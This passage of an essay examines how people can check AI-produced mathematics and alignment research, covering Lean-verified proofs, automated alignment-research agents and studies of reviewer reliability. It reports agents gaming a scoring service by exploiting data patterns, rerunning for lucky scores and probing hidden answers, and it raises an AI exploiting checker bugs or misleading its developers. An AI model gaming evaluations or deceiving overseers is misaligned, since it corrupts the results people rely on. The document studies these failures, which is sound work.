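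Suppose the missing region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour forms a chain with every red or green region that connects to it through other red or green regions. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing region. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it closes a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow regions can't cross the ring, so swapping those two colours in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

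This argument is correct. With five neighbours, two of them share a colour, and Kempe freed that colour by making two swaps, each protected by its own ring. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that the rings can cross. Either swap is safe by itself, but the first can break the ring that protects the second, and the second can then bring back the colour Kempe was trying to remove. Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which this happens. The map can still be coloured with four colours, so it is a counterexample to Kempe's method of proof but not to the theorem.

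Kempe wrongly assumed that the second swap remained safe after the first. He had not written this down as a step, so two judges who each checked one swap would both have approved. Once Heawood had drawn the map, anyone could confirm the problem with coloured pencils. The case supports Christiano's view that a flaw is easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out, and Wentworth's view that a flaw can stay hidden for a long time until then.

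Kempe's idea was good, and readers could understand why it was promising without noticing that his proof failed. Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are enough for any map, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on Kempe's approach when they proved the four colour theorem with a computer in 1976.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof consisted of roughly 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data, which ruled out thousands of possible arrangements one at a time. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it, and the editor told Hales that they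 had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Hales then organised a project to have a program check the proof instead of referees. People had to write out every step in code, down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). This took about 20 person-years and produced around 500,000 lines. The project finished in 2014 and settled the doubt the referees had left.

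AI systems can now write formal proofs. Hales reports that Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. At the Kepler project's pace of 25,000 lines per person per year, that would have taken 520 person-years. This comparison overstates the work saved, because AI-written code tends to be long. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and pruning cut the result from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Even so, it has become practical to formally check new results within days. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean was ready the next day.

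### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians had read Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before any computer checked it. In autumn 2026, AI systems began to produce formal proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, so a computer had often checked a proof before any person understood it.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, as is normal in research mathematics. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

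One of the results was the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best than current methods guarantee. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for her whole career. She found that the paper on the conjecture cited earlier work without saying why it applied, and that its central construction was a bizarre recursive code unlike the ones specialists had tried. She called it "some alien craziness". She asked another AI model what the construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

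The paper had a Lean proof, so she could know the conjecture was true without understanding the paper. Without Lean, the best-qualified referee would have been someone who found the text impossible to read without AI help. She thought there was a lot to learn from the paper, but still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

### A proof that people took apart

People understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture much sooner. The conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits by reading far fewer bits than an ordinary computer needs.

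If a quantum program reads the input $T$ times, the chance that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most $2T$. The influence of a bit measures how much the polynomial changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has an influence that is not too small for the polynomial's degree. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, look for an influential bit in the remaining polynomial, and repeat until the unread bits hardly matter. It can then estimate the quantum program's answer, so the quantum program can't have an enormous advantage on most inputs.

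A start-up called Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system running an unreleased Claude model. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice, and that Lean checked every version. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least about $1/d^6$.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that he has not yet understood the proof but believes it because Lean has checked it and human experts have gone over and understood it. Four of these experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, wrote an explanation for other researchers within days of the announcement. They had previously proved a special case, so they knew much of what the proof needed.

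The mathematicians who checked the proof could follow an idea they had not found themselves, as judges are meant to do in the design with an intuitive proposer. It helped that the proof's field had well-prepared readers. But specialists had also tried for years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, so preparation doesn't explain the whole difference; some proofs are much easier to break into parts.

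Another group of researchers did not use formal checking. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, and that their own contribution was to verify the argument carefully and then simplify it.

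### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In its simplest form, it is the claim that the number of primes up to $n$ is close to what you would expect if each number $x$ had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than $\sqrt n$. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,627. The error is 129, well under the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

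On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code had 17.4 million lines, so someone who looked at one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to see them all.

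Volunteers checked it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered four questions:

1. **Is the statement the Riemann hypothesis?** The statement was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, and experts in number theory and Lean had examined it there.
2. **Does the code run without errors?** Dozens of people ran it, and all obtained the same exported proof.
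3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The last check matters because Lean has had faults. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions past bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug to prove something false. To get a false proof past this check, an attacker would have had to find a weakness shared by several separately written programs. Two of the programs also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Barstad had imagined an AI defending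 its answers this way. The volunteers also ran the programs on an inert copy of the proof, so that hidden instructions in the source code couldn't interfere.

None of this required anyone to know why the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to other mathematicians explaining the new ideas, and Aaronson expects that to take years. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already made sense of the proof of a weaker AI result from earlier in the autumn. That result confined the interesting zeros of Riemann's function to a band around the line where the hypothesis puts them.

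### What the program can't check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number above 2. Buzzard shows a short piece of Lean code that appears to state the theorem, but the statement in the code is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

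People would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement has no counterexamples, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Buzzard counted about 38 of 290 OpenAI results in the October release whose Lean code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

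Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The definitions needed to read the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

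The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray counts 175,187 files, two of which contain the whole claim. Only those two need human judgement, so a person can read them and leave the proof, which is thousands of times longer than the statement, to the programs.

Programs like Lean can't check most arguments. Lean could confirm that a transit plan saves time in a precisely described city, but not that the description fits the real city. Someone who argued for the plan in ordinary language would, like Kempe, have to rely on readers to notice a missing step.

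Aaronson observes that by 20 November, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean proofs but none that had them.

### Checked but not understood

Some mathematicians are willing to rely on a proof-checking program. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum information, proved a weak version of a theorem in 2016 and hoped to return to the strong version. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that when an AI proof of the strong version appeared, he presumed it was correct before reading it, partly because it reportedly came with a formal version. Hales says he values the consistency and reliability of mathematics, and formal checking supplies both.

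Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this standard, the 17 million lines are not yet a proof. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and rely on what readers already know.

Their definition reflects a real reason people do mathematics, but under it Kempe's argument would have been a good candidate for eleven years, because it was short, easy to share, and gave readers a real insight. The definition also provides no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. An engineer or overseer who needs to know whether a statement is true can use the program's verdict, whatever philosophers call the code.

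The mathematician Sophie Huiberts argues in *Community and Company* that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She thinks OpenAI neglected this duty when it released hundreds of unpolished papers, and that this sets the literature back. In later releases, OpenAI partly concedes the point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the new results mean.

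In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues like the idea of formalizing all of mathematics in code but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They say that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Buzzard is excited about AI, but in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) he describes many colleagues as upset and compares their reactions to the stages of grief.

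Aaronson has little doubt about the Riemann proof, but he expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves. This understanding is more useful than just knowing that the theorem is true, because number theorists might use the ideas to prove many other theorems or to show that a promising approach to another problem will never work.

Mathematicians can partly understand a new proof quickly. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which says that computing the permanent, a certain quantity defined from a grid of numbers, takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the grid's size. A day later, Aaronson could describe the outline. Both proofs seemed to compress a supposed short calculation and then finish with diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list.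 This let him explain how the proofs avoid one well-known obstacle in the field. He suspected that they also avoid a second but could not yet say how. Lean had checked the thousands of steps in between, so he could spend his time on the idea.

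## AI agents that do alignment research and are graded by score

Lean can verify a proof, but most AI safety research has no comparable checker. Even so, alignment research is the job people most often suggest splitting between an AI proposer and a human judge. AI systems would think of ideas and run experiments, and people would decide which results to believe. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of this plan on a problem where a computer could do most of the judging.

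### Nine agents and one number

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The teacher labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student learns from those labels. The teacher stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

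$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's performance}-\text{teacher's performance}}{\text{best possible performance}-\text{teacher's performance}}.$$

The best possible performance is what the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible performance is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

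The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. They had no instructions on how to organise their work. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the student, and sent the student's predictions to a remote scoring service, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and stored their code where the others could copy it. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

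Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without the vague suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human figure. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made the results worse.

One method, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues call "alien", examines how the student's network represents each training example. It favours examples whose labels match those of similar examples and trains the student on the best half, which gave a PGR of 0.75. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Someone screening the ideas on paper might have rejected them, but because the ideas could be tested and scored, nobody had to see in advance why they would work. The researchers thought that inventing the methods would have taken them far longer than understanding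 and verifying them did.

The methods carried over only partly to new tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the two best to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs, adjusting only their settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human figure for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where it relied on the student's own poor first guesses. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which could have been chance. This is weak evidence that such methods can't work at that scale, because they tried only one method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

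### Higher scores without better methods

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some ignored the teacher and used accidental patterns in the data to guess the right answers. Others reran a method until it got a lucky score, or used the scoring service's replies to learn about the hidden answers. The researchers had predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the set-up, but the agents found new ways around it. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

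An agent that may try as often as it likes can raise its best score substantially by luck alone. Suppose a method's real PGR is 0.50 and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 runs will average about 0.63.

Testing on unfamiliar data did not expose every shortcut either, because on mathematics and code the accidental patterns also appeared in the harder questions the researchers had set aside as a test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend trying each idea on entirely new datasets. They conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that people will still have to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

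Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the agent's method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of those shares. This kept an agent from making up for failing one test by doing well on the others. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on the third, the ordinary average is 27%, but the geometric mean is zero.

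The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Another model read their code before any training began. Each of the ten faults also had one more test that the researchers never mentioned to the agents, and the agents' top method improved on the original model in all ten. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The researchers did not report any of the 39 flagged methods as their result for a fault.

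Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. But each human idea got a single attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

When an agent optimised for only one test, its improvement did not carry over to new tests, so the result depended heavily on which tests the researchers chose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that an agent has nothing to optimise for if a fault is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it.

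### Research that consists of arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved, as in the search for a higher PGR.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because people have reliable ways of checking it.
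- In conceptual research, they can't run a test or check a proof before they have to decide, so they can only think about the arguments and discuss them. Philosophy is his main example.

Carlsmith classifies research as normal science or conceptual by how people can check it, not by how much insight it took. Relativity took an enormous conceptual leap, but he counts it as normal science because physicists could check the mathematics and the predictions. He counts the original papers on amplification and debate as conceptual because they offered new informal arguments about AI systems that nobody could yet build.

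Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. So he is fairly optimistic about automating alignment experiments and more worried about automating conceptual arguments.

A judge can look at the work itself or at the process that produced it. To assess a textbook on string theory, a reader might try to follow its claims or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob seems unable to invent such a story. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

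People can mostly judge work directly, with AI help if necessary, when there is a measurement, an experiment or a proof. This gets harder the further the work is from anything they understand. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if someone divided the task for them and let them watch AI systems debate it.

The judge then has to rely more on the process. Developers could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1, see how it does at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its behaviour at difficulty 3, where they can't check the answers. They could also use tools that reveal what the AI is trying to do. The first approach has the same weakness as relying on Ramanujan's record, since an AI that behaves well only where people can check its answers would pass the test at difficulty 2. Carlsmith accepts that this approach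 fails if an AI is deliberately misleading its developers.

He thinks people can use AI in alignment research before solving this. Agents could first do much of the experimental work, including experiments on oversight. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps readers find them. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build systems that can do the conceptual work as well as top human experts.

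In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. They observe that even a programme made up of experiments ends with a question that has no score: how likely is the next model to be secretly pursuing goals of its own? Someone has to decide how much evidence each experiment provides on this and then combine it.

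Combining results incorrectly can produce very large errors, even if each paper is entirely correct about its own experiment. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous starts at 50%, and each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become $3^{10}$ (59,049) to 1. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that there is still a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of danger is then about 10% of 50%, or 5%, which is nearly 3,000 times as high as if the papers were independent.

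Splitting the question up does not remove the difficulty, because one of the parts might be how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues also think that existing oversight methods handle connected uncertainties poorly. Prover-estimator debate takes them into account, but its guarantee needs an impractically large estimator when a claim has many parts.

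They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because training AI for reviewers' approval leaves in the errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

### A client who doesn't know what to ask for

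Wentworth, who doubts that checking is generally easier than making, drew a stronger conclusion in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would not know which questions to ask or which answers made sense, and that a more capable AI would not fix this. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible.

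In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. The model only predicts what text would follow the question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

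People usually improve a process by finding and correcting errors, but these clients don't know that anything has gone wrong. A better interface might help, though its designer would have to know which misunderstandings to prevent. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial knowledge makes clients more likely to notice an error.

Readers objected that his argument proves too much, since most office work is thinking that one person has delegated to another. A reviewer of the essay added that if people couldn't recognise good ideas they hadn't had themselves, someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. This is a good reply to the claim that a judge must already be an expert. But the reviewer also granted that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and then follow reckless plans.

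Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed reply in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He argues that graders don't need to know the answer to a research question if they can tell whether an agent is improving its beliefs sensibly. They would look at how the agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To keep their own opinions out of the grades, they would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers could also train an agent only on material from before 2020 and see whether it rediscovers later results.

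Clymer's reply weakens Wentworth's argument considerably, because it shows how people could train an agent to reach conclusions they don't already hold by judging its process instead of its work. The plan then depends on agents continuing to reason honestly when the questions become too hard to grade, and Clymer says it fails if they are seriously misaligned. The test on later results also covers only problems that people have since solved.

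One commenter objected that the worry is about work that is "very subtly bad", and that finding a model's mistakes in mathematics or code could take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that if people can identify such mistakes in training, the agents will learn to look for them. This answer doesn't address the mistakes people can't identify, which were Wentworth's concern from the start.

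### How well reviewers do

Several recent studies measure how reliably people and models judge research. Many of these studies used human-written papers, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI-written work.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several reviewers helps a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, a weakness that Fox and colleagues also found in judges of medical notes. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flags everything would score well.

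Deciding whether a review has found a known error is much easier. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models judged whether reviews had found errors planted in scientific papers. One of the researchers repeated 132 of these judgments for a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127.

False alarms are a drawback of AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of the papers, and at least as good as the worst for 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised important problems more often than the best human reviewer did, but more of their criticisms were wrong.

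Human reviewers are an uncertain standard. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that writes whole papers and an automated reviewer that grades them. The automated reviewer agreed with human decisions about as well as people agree with each other. That is a modest achievement, because two groups of people who reviewed the same conference submissions scored only 0.66 for agreement, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

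Agreement was also low in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which examined 40 data analyses that had reached opposing answers to the same research questions. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training judged from a summary whether each analysis contained an error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. Their agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A majority passed 31 of the analyses, and an AI reviewer gave the same verdict as the majority on 28 of the 40. Analyses on both sides of each question passed, so readers could not tell from a passing review which answer to believe.

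Reviewers may also be better at checking technical details than at judging what a result means. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. In another test, an agent's audit and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found mistakes in both audits.

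Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, came closest to testing conceptual research. They collected 951 criticisms of positions in subjects such as philosophy, politics and AI safety, and rated how good each one was. They reasoned that people who disagree about a large question, such as whether utilitarianism is true, can often still agree on whether a particular objection is good.

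One of the positions is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise is only about what she believes. A better objection is that the second premise brings in the "ought", because it implies that her moral beliefs are true. On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts gave the first objection between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave the second objection between 0.95 and 1.

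Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models ranked two criticisms of the same position in the wrong order, counting clear-cut mistakes more heavily. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model they tested, had 0.080. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. They suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the test may also have been too easy, because the researchers often wrote the strong criticisms, and a model could have recognised their writing style.
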